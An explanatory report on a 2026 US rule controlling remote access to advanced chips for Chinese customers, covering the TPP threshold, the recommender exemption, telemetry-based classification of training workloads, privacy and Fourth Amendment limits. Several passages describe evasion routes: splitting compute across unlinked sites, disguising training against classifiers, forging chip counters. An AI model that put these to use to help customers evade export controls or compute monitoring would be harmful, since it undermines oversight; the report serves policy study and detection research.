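In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore offer remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence. In Wiley's view, the interim final rule narrows that position considerably but does not overturn it.

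It does so by controlling the chips according to how their owner will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, 744.24, to the export regulations. A company needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- It exports advanced chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
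- It has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives someone direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power.
- That user, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
- The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power.

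The words "direct or indirect" cover cases like the reseller. If a Malaysian data centre rents to the Singapore company, which rents to a laboratory in Shanghai, the data centre is still giving the laboratory access.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already owns. Under US export law, a change in who uses an item, or for what, can count as a transfer even if the item never moves. Morrison Foerster says a data centre needs a licence if it switches from permitted customers to Chinese ones above the threshold, whether or not it took part in the original export. Chips can also remain subject to the rule after changing hands several times or being installed in a foreign-made server.

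The export regulations define knowledge more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness that something is highly probable. Officials may infer this awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". If the Singapore company mentions its colleagues in Shanghai in an email to the Malaysian provider, and the provider decides to ask no questions, the provider may already have knowledge. A provider that asked sensible questions and received convincing forgeries probably doesn't have knowledge.

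A reluctant provider falls somewhere between these two. It hasn't avoided any particular fact, because it never looked closely enough to come across one. To address this, the bureau requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip manufacturers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. A provider that skipped the checks can't easily claim that it had no means of knowing. But "robust" is a matter of judgement, and a provider can satisfy many interpretations of it by buying a screening service and filing the results.

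The due diligence is also broader than the licence requirement. It covers ownership and control of any kind, while the need for a licence depends on where a company is headquartered. For example, three Chinese citizens living in Shanghai might own a company whose office and managers are in Singapore. The provider ought to find out who the owners are, but it may not need a licence. If the Singapore office is only a mailing address and the owners run the company from Shanghai, the provider probably does need one.

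The bureau describes the rule as a control on overseas data centres. A chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, so a Chinese company renting it there appears to fall outside section 744.24. The reports proposed in 2024 would have covered such a customer if it trained a large model.

**Existing customers.** A data centre that was already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies when the bureau published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027). Otherwise it faces "future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs a steady supply of new chips.

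The provider has to obtain the licence in that time, not just apply for it. A long-standing executive order gives US agencies up to 90 days to resolve an export licence application or refer it to the president, so a provider that applied on the first day might still be waiting on the last day. The bureau says it will judge applications case by case, which gives little indication of how many it will approve.

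Applying for a licence also carries a risk, because if officials come to treat some past rentals as violations, the provider will already have given them the customer's name, the number of chips and the start date. Morrison Foerster says the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind. Wise suggests that companies with doubts about their past conduct consider voluntary self-disclosure. An honest provider may well do that, but one that expects nobody to notice has a reason to end the contract quietly or let the customer return under another name.

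The rule took effect immediately, and the bureau is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Providers can ask for changes to the threshold or the definitions, but the 90-day deadline is only four weeks after comments close, so they will probably have to comply before they know whether the bureau will make those changes.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of the end customer, because the bureau sees an unusual risk of diversion there. Shipments to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls, so governments in the region now have their own reasons to ask local data centres who their tenants are.

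The US government gets most of its information under this system from licence applications, in which providers must describe the Chinese customers they want to keep. The bureau's summary includes no requirement to report customers a provider has turned away, although repeated refusals to companies with the same directors would be useful intelligence. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described data centres as "on the front lines of national security laws" in February. Providers are doing a good part of the government's investigative work, but the rule gives them little reason to share what they find.

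**Congress.** The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and a new version in January 2026. The bill would bring remote access itself under export-control law, which would give the bureau a firmer basis than a rule about the use of hardware. Section 744.24 doesn't depend on the bill. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step". Supporters of a statute can argue that a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. The same November document formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

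### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

To get the aggregate, one adds up the TPP of all the chips, according to the export regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them. Dividing the threshold by the figure for one chip gives

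12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre can therefore give a Chinese customer access to 757 H100s without reaching the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. Servers usually hold eight of these chips, so this is about 95 servers. Newer chips use up the allowance faster:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
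| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |

This threshold is very low by the standards of earlier US policy. Biden's 2023 order was aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s at eight-bit precision. The 2024 reports would have concerned a handful of companies. The 2026 rule applies to any Chinese customer with a moderately large rental, which means that many more providers have to check whether they have such a customer.

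It is still high enough to allow serious work, because TPP measures speed and takes no account of time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stated in its technical report that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. On 757 chips the same work would take

2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours,

or about five months. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in about two. A patient customer could thus repeat the run in a single data centre without anyone needing a licence. V3 is an old model by now, and a frontier run would take far longer at this speed, so the threshold does slow a developer down. A limit on total chip-hours would catch the patient customer, but it would also catch a harmless business that rents a few chips for many years.

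Splitting the work is another way to stay under the threshold, but the rule covers the simplest version by adding together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider can't put 500 H100s in one building and 500 in the next, connect them, and treat them as separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

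That is sensible compliance advice, but it also describes how to stay below the threshold. Three unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would hold 2,100 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used, with about 11.1 million TPP at each site. The slow connections between them would severely hamper one large training run, but would barely affect smaller experiments or copies of a finished model answering users' questions. If the sites belong to three different companies, each may be unaware of the other two.

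It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. The bureau's introduction refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold individually but well above it together. Until the bureau settles the point, a cautious provider would add up their use, and might then have to choose which customers to keep.

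### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The bureau cites online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says these functions don't pose the same threat to national security. Several large Chinese internet companies run shops and apps for users around the world, and they need machines near those users.

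The rest of the rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it uses, both of which a provider can investigate from the outside. The exemption depends on what the customer runs, which cloud providers promise in their standard terms not to look at. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, both recommends videos and builds language models. If a similar company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and says they are all for recommendations, the provider has to decide whether to believe it.

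The simplest evidence is a signed statement from the customer. The May 2025 guidance already lists end-user certifications among the steps a company can take, and one for this purpose could name the app, the region it serves and the number of chips it needs. Such a statement reveals little that the customer would want to keep private. It is weak evidence, but if the customer lies in it, the provider has a reason to end the contract and investigators have a specific claim to disprove.

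A provider can check parts of the statement against public facts. If the customer has no shop or app with users in the region, the claim is probably false. If it has 50 million users there, the provider could compare the number of chips with what other retailers or media companies rent for an audience of that size. This would expose a crude lie, such as a claim to need 10,000 chips for an app that hardly anyone uses, but probably not a customer that exaggerates its needs by a third.

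A provider can learn somewhat more from network traffic. A system that recommends products to shoppers receives many small requests, returns short answers, and is busier when people are awake. Training typically produces a different pattern. But recommender systems need training too, and some of the newest have designs related to those of language models. In 2024, researchers at Meta described one such system with 1.5 trillion parameters. A provider that saw only power draw and traffic might find it very hard to distinguish that system's training from the kind the rule is meant to stop.

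A provider could avoid the problem by selling recommendations as a finished service. The customer would upload its catalogue and its users' clicks, and only the provider's software would run on the machines. The provider would know what the chips were for without reading the data. Small retailers might accept this, but a large social media company regards its recommender as its most valuable secret and is unlikely to replace it with a standard product or give the provider its code. It might let an independent auditor inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and tell the provider only whether the company's claim was true. That would prove what the software was on the day of the inspection, but the company could install something else a week later.

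Mixed use is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose the customer with 2,000 H100s uses 1,500 for recommendations and 500 for other AI work. If the provider may leave the exempt chips out of its total, the other 500 come to about 7.9 million TPP and need no licence. If the true split is 1,200 and 800, the 800 come to about 12.7 million TPP and do need one. The customer can reassign those 300 chips by software in minutes, and a provider without a licence would then be breaking the law. Recommendation traffic also falls at night, when the idle chips could run almost any other work.

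The published explanations settle some of this. In its introduction, the bureau presents the exemption as a limit on the licence requirement, immediately after the 90-day deadline, so a data centre that has long served a Chinese online shop apparently needs no licence to continue. Morrison Foerster treats the connection between the two provisions as a separate question, which suggests that a provider shouldn't rely on the introduction alone. The only guidance on proof in the rule's summary is the two examples and the reason.

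Until the bureau says what evidence it will accept, the knowledge standard applies. A provider that collected a signed statement, compared it with the customer's public business and looked at the pattern of traffic could fairly argue that it did not know of any other use. A provider that accepted the word "recommender" on a form, while the machines ran at full load day and night with hardly any outside traffic, would have a much weaker case. However, customers with something to hide will prefer the second provider, which gives it a commercial advantage at least until someone asks to see its logs.

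## Measuring and classifying workloads without reading customer data

Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre may have to know how much computing power a Chinese customer can use and, for the recommender exemption, what the customer does with it. Other laws set thresholds for the total computation in a training run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, adds duties for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators have relied on developers' own figures for total computation. A provider could check those figures without opening customers' files, because it can estimate the amount of computation fairly well from its billing records. Identifying the kind of computation takes more data and goes wrong more often.

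### Counting operations

Compute measurement is mostly multiplication:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A chip's utilisation is its average speed as a share of its peak speed. In practice this is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Take a customer that rents 758 H100s for 90 days. That is the smallest number of H100s that exceeds the threshold in the November rule. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. If the chips average 40% of their peak, the total is

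758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the same pace, the customer would need just over a year to reach that threshold and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in Biden's 2023 order.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours almost exactly, since it bills for them. It has to guess the utilisation and the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the guesses matter a good deal:

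| Average utilisation | Total with 16-bit numbers | Total with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 100% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 11.7 × 10²⁴ |

The bottom row is an upper limit that no real training run reaches, but it is the only row a provider can defend without knowing anything about the customer's software. This limit is below the EU threshold with 16-bit numbers, so the provider could clear the customer from billing records alone. It is above the threshold if the customer used 8-bit numbers, and the provider would then have to find out more.

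The range can be much wider. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives peak speeds for Nvidia's older A100 that run from 19.5 trillion operations per second in one 32-bit format to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. TPP largely avoids this problem because it adjusts for bit length, so an H100 scores almost the same in either of the formats above. A threshold on training runs could also adjust for bit length. It would also have to specify which operations count, because developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, which makes the chip perform more operations than the training method strictly needs.

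Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure actual activity where they can. The most familiar reading, GPU utilisation in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, is misleading for this purpose because it shows only the share of time in which the GPU (a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip) was running anything at all. It can be 100% while the chip does 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of.

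*Penrose* (2025), a paper on profiling GPUs while preserving privacy, lists better counters on the A100. They separately record how long the chip's matrix units spent on floating-point and on integer work, which would help to narrow down the number format. But reading such counters adds a lot of overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the overhead of one system that collects them through Nvidia's profiling software at 1,200% to 5,300%, which no customer paying by the hour would accept.

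*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. The provider often controls the host, but a customer that rents whole machines may run the system software itself. The provider would then depend more on what it can measure from outside the machine, such as power and network traffic.

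A record of which machines communicated with each other also lets the provider divide the customer's total operations among separate workloads, because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange data. The 758 chips might have worked on one model or on ten, and the billing records would be the same in both cases. If the customer divided the chips evenly among ten models, each run used only about 2.3 × 10²³ operations.

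Electricity might seem an even simpler measure, since every operation uses some energy. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, the power a chip draws is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as idle power and cooling. If *r* were constant, a meter would give the total directly. But *r* depends on the number format, the voltage and even the particular numbers being multiplied, and the operator of the machine can change all of these. From measurements on A100s, they calculated that in the worst case a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared format. A schedule designed to hide work really did conceal at least 0.41 times that amount. With extra powers for the inspector, such as re-running the declared work under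 the same conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059. A meter on its own is therefore good evidence that a chip was busy and poor evidence of how much it computed, at least when somebody wants to mislead the person reading it.

### The physical signs of training

Workload classification works because different software makes hardware behave differently. When a finished language model answers a question, which is called inference, the chips do a forward pass that turns input into output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights should change, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

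The update step in training moves a lot of data but does relatively little arithmetic, so the chip's power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step did the most to make training recognisable.

Large training runs also follow a regular cycle. Roughly once a second, thousands of chips compute, stop to combine their results, and start again, and the power draw of the whole data centre rises and falls with them. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests arrive irregularly and the servers keep adding and dropping them. Internet traffic also helps to distinguish training from inference.

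Most researchers train a classifier to detect these signs, though a provider could write rules by hand. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from each chip every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out of the chip. They split the record into 30-second windows and summarised each with figures such as average power and how regularly the pattern repeated. They then trained a random forest of 400 decision trees on labelled examples. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the forest combines the trees' votes.

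The result is a probability that the window shows training, and somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set it low to avoid missing any training, and a provider to set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. A reluctant provider could set it so high that the system hardly ever raised an alarm, and still say truthfully that it monitors every workload.

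### What the 2024 claims rested on

In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that providers could "likely" detect large training and inference workloads. They cited research that had reached 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster for researchers. Ansari later described this as accuracy "in identifying AI training", but the MIT data can't support that reading. All the labelled jobs were AI training jobs, and the task was to identify which neural network each one was training, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), the source of the 95% figure, used the same data to distinguish between models, so the figure doesn't measure how well training can be distinguished from inference.

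Heim and colleagues listed some reasons for caution. The researchers had mostly generated the labelled workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate might be too high when each error could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more pessimistic, and thought classification from measures such as power would likely be difficult. But they were considering governments, which would try harder than most commercial customers to hide their training runs, so the two judgements don't really conflict.

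### What later tests found

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other heavy computing, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, on nine Nvidia GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. In 421 of the runs, they disguised training as something else.

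The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. When it had examples from eight GPU models, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised workloads from a ninth. With examples from only one type of consumer GPU, its accuracy on data centre chips often fell below 50%. A provider would therefore need examples from a variety of GPUs, but might not need new examples for each new chip.

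Average accuracy fell to 95.2% when the classifier had no examples of the disguise being used. When the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked, it caught between 43% and 87% of the training, depending on the method. It caught at least 99.6% when training ran on several chips at once. The multi-chip result matters more for regulation because developers don't train frontier models on a single chip.

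However, "several" meant at most eight. The whole experiment took about 117 chip-hours, which the customer with 758 H100s would use in just over nine minutes.

Gargiulo and Kulp covered a narrower range of hardware but measured it in much finer detail. They recorded the current flowing into a single H200 about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had no examples of. They also recorded four ways of disguising training. An improved classifier, given no examples of the disguise being tested, caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the optimiser update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training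 by 28% to 69%, so a customer using one would lose a lot of speed and might still be caught.

A provider usually has the customer's own statement of what it is running, which these classifiers don't use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like, in this case inference and idling on one H200, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, without having been given examples of either. It also caught all 188 bursts of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds.

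Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 758 chips with one detector each would give the provider about 86 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, and a sensible system would wait for many chips to raise the alarm together, but nobody has shown how well that works. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector was in alarm nearly all the time the chip was idle. If the recording contains training, the detector can learn to treat training as normal.

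The evidence for whole data centres comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, modelled a site's power draw and searched it for the rhythm of a large training run. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate produces about three false alarms per site per day, but combining a day's readings reduced the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% for the whole day. The best disguise they found hid 13% of runs for a day, and in a small training experiment it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

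These tests make the case for classification much stronger than it was in 2024, but none of them included a real training run on thousands of chips. Providers host such runs, and many already collect this kind of data. They could test a classifier on their in-house training runs, without using any customer records, and publish the error rates.

### What the label leaves out

A provider that correctly labels a workload as training still doesn't know what the model is for. Two runs of the same size and design can produce very similar power use and network traffic even if one trains on text about cookery and the other on text about virology. The provider also can't tell whether the model will have dangerous abilities, because these depend on the data and the training method as well as the amount of computation.

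Training and inference aren't always clearly separate. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time, so a provider might see long stretches of apparent inference with short updates in between. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that counts as one training run.

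Other workloads can look like training. The datacentre detector finds a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues note that bulk testing of a finished model, or a group of servers that only process incoming prompts, may have one too. None of these researchers tried to distinguish training a recommender system from training a language model, so a provider that relies on the exemption in the November rule can't cite a published accuracy figure for that distinction.

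### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier gives mostly wrong answers when it searches for something rare. Imagine a provider that handles 100,000 workloads in a year, of which 20 are training runs that it must report. Its classifier is 99% accurate both ways, meaning that it flags 99% of reportable workloads and clears 99% of the rest. It will flag about 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20 reportable runs and

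99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged workloads are reportable.

Now let the provider examine only its 200 largest workloads, and assume that these include all 20 reportable ones. It still finds about 20, but the number of false alarms falls to

180 × 0.01 ≈ 2.

With the size filter, about nine in ten of the flagged workloads are reportable. To do as well without it, the classifier could misclassify only one harmless workload in roughly 55,000. At the 3.06% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the provider would get about 3,060 false alarms without the filter and five or six with it. Their figure applies to 30-second windows, and a provider that watched a workload for weeks could probably do better by combining many windows. But the errors would tend to repeat, because a harmless workload that resembles training in one window will probably resemble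 it in others.

For customers, a false alarm is a loss of privacy. The provider may ask what the workload was, study its records more closely, request access to the content, or give the customer's name to a government. The filter reduces the number of innocent customers who go through some of this from about fifty for every reportable run to one for every ten reportable runs. The provider can also choose the 200 workloads from bills it has to prepare anyway, and it has no reason to collect detailed signals on the other 99,800.

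Frequent false alarms also suit a provider that would rather not know. If staff find nothing in 98 of every 100 alerts, they will soon stop checking carefully, and the provider can blame the classifier for whatever they miss.

Filtering by size works only if the reportable workloads are large and the provider measures each one as a whole. A customer that spreads its work over several accounts or companies can make each part look ordinary. Size is also a weaker filter for the November rule, because its threshold is so low. For that rule, the provider can use identity checks to find the customers with a parent company in China and look closely only at those.

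### What usage metadata gives away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the readings reveal none of the model's weights, training data or code. That is a fair description of what they collected, but it understates what someone could infer from the readings.

Say a developer starts using 20,000 chips on 3 March and runs them at a steady load until mid-June. Then a few hundred of the same chips start exchanging small amounts of data with the internet. Somebody who saw only this would know that a large model had finished training, that testing had begun, and that a launch was probably weeks away. A rival could bring forward its own release or cut its prices first, and an investor could trade on the information.

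They could also guess the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Developers have often used about 20 tokens per parameter. On that assumption, the 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example would train a model of about 140 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. Many developers now prefer smaller models and more text, and at 100 tokens per parameter the model would have about 62 billion parameters. This estimate is crude, but it would still be useful to a competitor months before the launch.

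Finer signals reveal more. Tang and colleagues used 60 seconds of seven GPU readings to identify, with up to 93% accuracy, which of 26 neural networks was running. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Five of those seven readings are also among the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used. Tang's method works only for networks the classifier has examples of, so it wouldn't expose a secret design, but it might well show that a customer had adopted a known one. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other work in which researchers recovered network designs and even weights from physical signals. Attacks like these generally need much more detailed measurements than one reading a second, which is a good reason not to collect more detail than the classification requires.

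### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

The most effective protection is a usage threshold, because a provider can't leak measurements it never took. Ansari describes a version by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory limit, without looking at data or code. A provider could collect only billing data until the first warning. However, some customers would stop just short of that point, and providers need most of the coarser signals to maintain their machines, regardless of regulation.

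Coarse reporting bands protect the information that leaves the provider. Instead of "2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, from 3 March to 1 June", a report could put the total between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ and name only the half-year. The government would lose little accuracy, because that customer's total falls in the same band at any utilisation from 30% to 50% and in either number format. It would lose some ability to catch a lie, since a provider could report a third of the true figure and often still be in the right band. Vague dates also make it harder to intervene during a run. Bands don't protect the exact figures that the provider keeps.

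Nine readings a second from 758 chips add up to about 53 billion in 90 days. The provider could classify each window of readings as it arrives, keep the label and delete the readings within days. It may not need to record continuously either. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with 5-second windows as with 30-second ones, and a run that lasts for weeks would show up in short samples taken at random times, although these could miss a brief burst of training. Short retention protects customers against thieves and against court orders that arrive after the deletion. But it also destroys the evidence an investigator would need to check the labels, so a rule requiring deletion would help a dishonest provider.

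Separating staff means that the people who handle monitoring records don't work on the provider's own models or sell its services, and that the system logs everyone who opens a record. The provider still collects the same data and keeps it for just as long, so the regulator loses no information, but customers can't see whether the separation works. Some leakage is also unavoidable, because the people who plan a data centre's capacity have to know that someone has booked 20,000 chips until June.

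The provider with 100,000 workloads could use all four. It would collect detailed signals only on the 200 largest, delete them after 30 days except for the 22 or so that the classifier flagged, have a separate team look into those, and report figures in bands for the 20 that turned out to be reportable. The provider should probably keep the logs for flagged workloads until the regulator has had time to question the report. If it also wanted to check the workloads that the classifier had cleared, it would have to keep a sample of those logs too, which would reduce the privacy of customers whom nobody suspects.

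## What the law lets a provider inspect and disclose

A provider that measures and classifies workloads builds up records that a government may want. In the United States, the Constitution limits what the government can make a provider search, and a 1986 statute limits what the provider may hand over voluntarily. European law adds limits for some customers.

Lu concluded in 2025 that the government could probably require providers to report names and usage figures, but would face serious constitutional challenges if it made them open customer content or break their own encryption. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 strengthened her argument about customer content.

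### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a search for evidence of a crime usually requires a warrant from a judge. The Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a provider can look through a customer's files for its own reasons and tell the police what it found without violating it. But if the provider searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent, and its search must meet the same standard as one by the police.

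The Supreme Court has never given a clear test for when a company's search makes it an agent of the government, so the regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits, have made their own. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company becomes an agent if it performs a public function, if the government compels the search, or if the two cooperate.

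Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report such material when they find it, but not to look for it. Many scan for it anyway, using software that calculates a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the codes of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it did this, because the law required only reporting. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for its monitoring.

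Lu applies the same distinction to AI. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required providers to report large training runs they knew about, but not to search for them, so she thinks it would not have turned them into government agents. A rule that made them inspect training data probably would. As far as outsiders know, the leading providers don't examine their customers' models now, and a provider that started just after a law required it would have trouble claiming it did so for business reasons. Citing its acceptable use policy, which bans illegal and harmful uses, seems a weak argument if it had never read training data to enforce that policy.

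The November 2026 rule requires providers to investigate, but mainly by asking customers who owns them. A customer that hands over its company documents to get an account has little ground to call that a search. The constitutional difficulty starts when the provider has to look inside the machines. The safest rule would therefore require a provider to disclose only what it already knows, and this would also be the easiest rule for a reluctant provider to accept.

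### What an alarm lets the government open

Even when a provider searches for its own reasons, the government may only repeat that search unless it has a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged files, and a government agent opened them without a warrant, though no Google employee had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent's search went further than Google's. The Tenth Circuit had ruled similarly in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), after AOL's filter flagged an email and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearing house for these reports, opened it. The court treated the center as part of the government for this purpose, although it is formally a private non-profit.

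The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree. In their view, the government already knows from a reliable hash match what is in the file, so opening it reveals nothing new. The government won this point in *Miller* partly because the trial court had found Google's matching sufficiently reliable.

A workload classifier is much less reliable than a hash match, and when reportable runs are rare, nearly all its alarms can be false. Even a court that followed *Miller* would have little reason to let an agency open a customer's files because of such an alarm. Lu thinks it would help if the provider's staff checked the alarm first, provided they had a business reason of their own for doing so. But then the rule in *Wilson*, which is meant to protect privacy, would lead more employees to look at more customers' records.

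It is also unclear how many customers a classifier searches when it runs over everyone's data and flags only a few. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, summarises his article on this problem in a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026). He argues that the size of a search depends mainly on how the filter is set and what it exposes to human observation, not on how much data passes through it.

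On this view, a government could have a provider scan 100,000 workloads and "search" only a small part of them. If the scan flagged 20 training runs above 10²⁵ operations, officials would learn something important about 20 customers, but only that the rest had no such run. A filter that flagged all training would expose far more. Regulators who want their scans to be upheld in court should define narrowly what gets flagged.

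### Content is better protected than chip-hours

The Fourth Amendment protects only information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy, no matter who searches it. Lu argues that encryption helps create that expectation, because a customer that encrypts its files locks them much as a traveller locks a briefcase. At least one federal court has compared encrypted files to items in an opaque container.

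Kerr argued against this in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from a government clever enough to read it. Lu's side replies that nobody can work out a modern key by being clever, so the key works like a lock. Kerr's argument seems right when an agency already holds encrypted files lawfully and manages to decrypt them, but it is weaker when the agency must first get the files from a provider.

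The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has made this dispute less important. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained from Google the location records of phones near the bank. Six of the nine justices held that this was a search, rejecting the government's argument that the phones' owners had given up their privacy by letting Google store the records. Writing for five of them, Justice Kagan compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A customer's code and training data seem to fit that description at least as well, whether or not they are encrypted.

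In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads the opinion as laying the groundwork for protecting a broad range of personal data in the cloud. Kerr called the opinion "surprising" and "expansive" in a comment for Stanford Law School, *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*. But the majority relied heavily on how hard it is to live without a phone, and a company that rents 5,000 chips under a negotiated contract is doing more than "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

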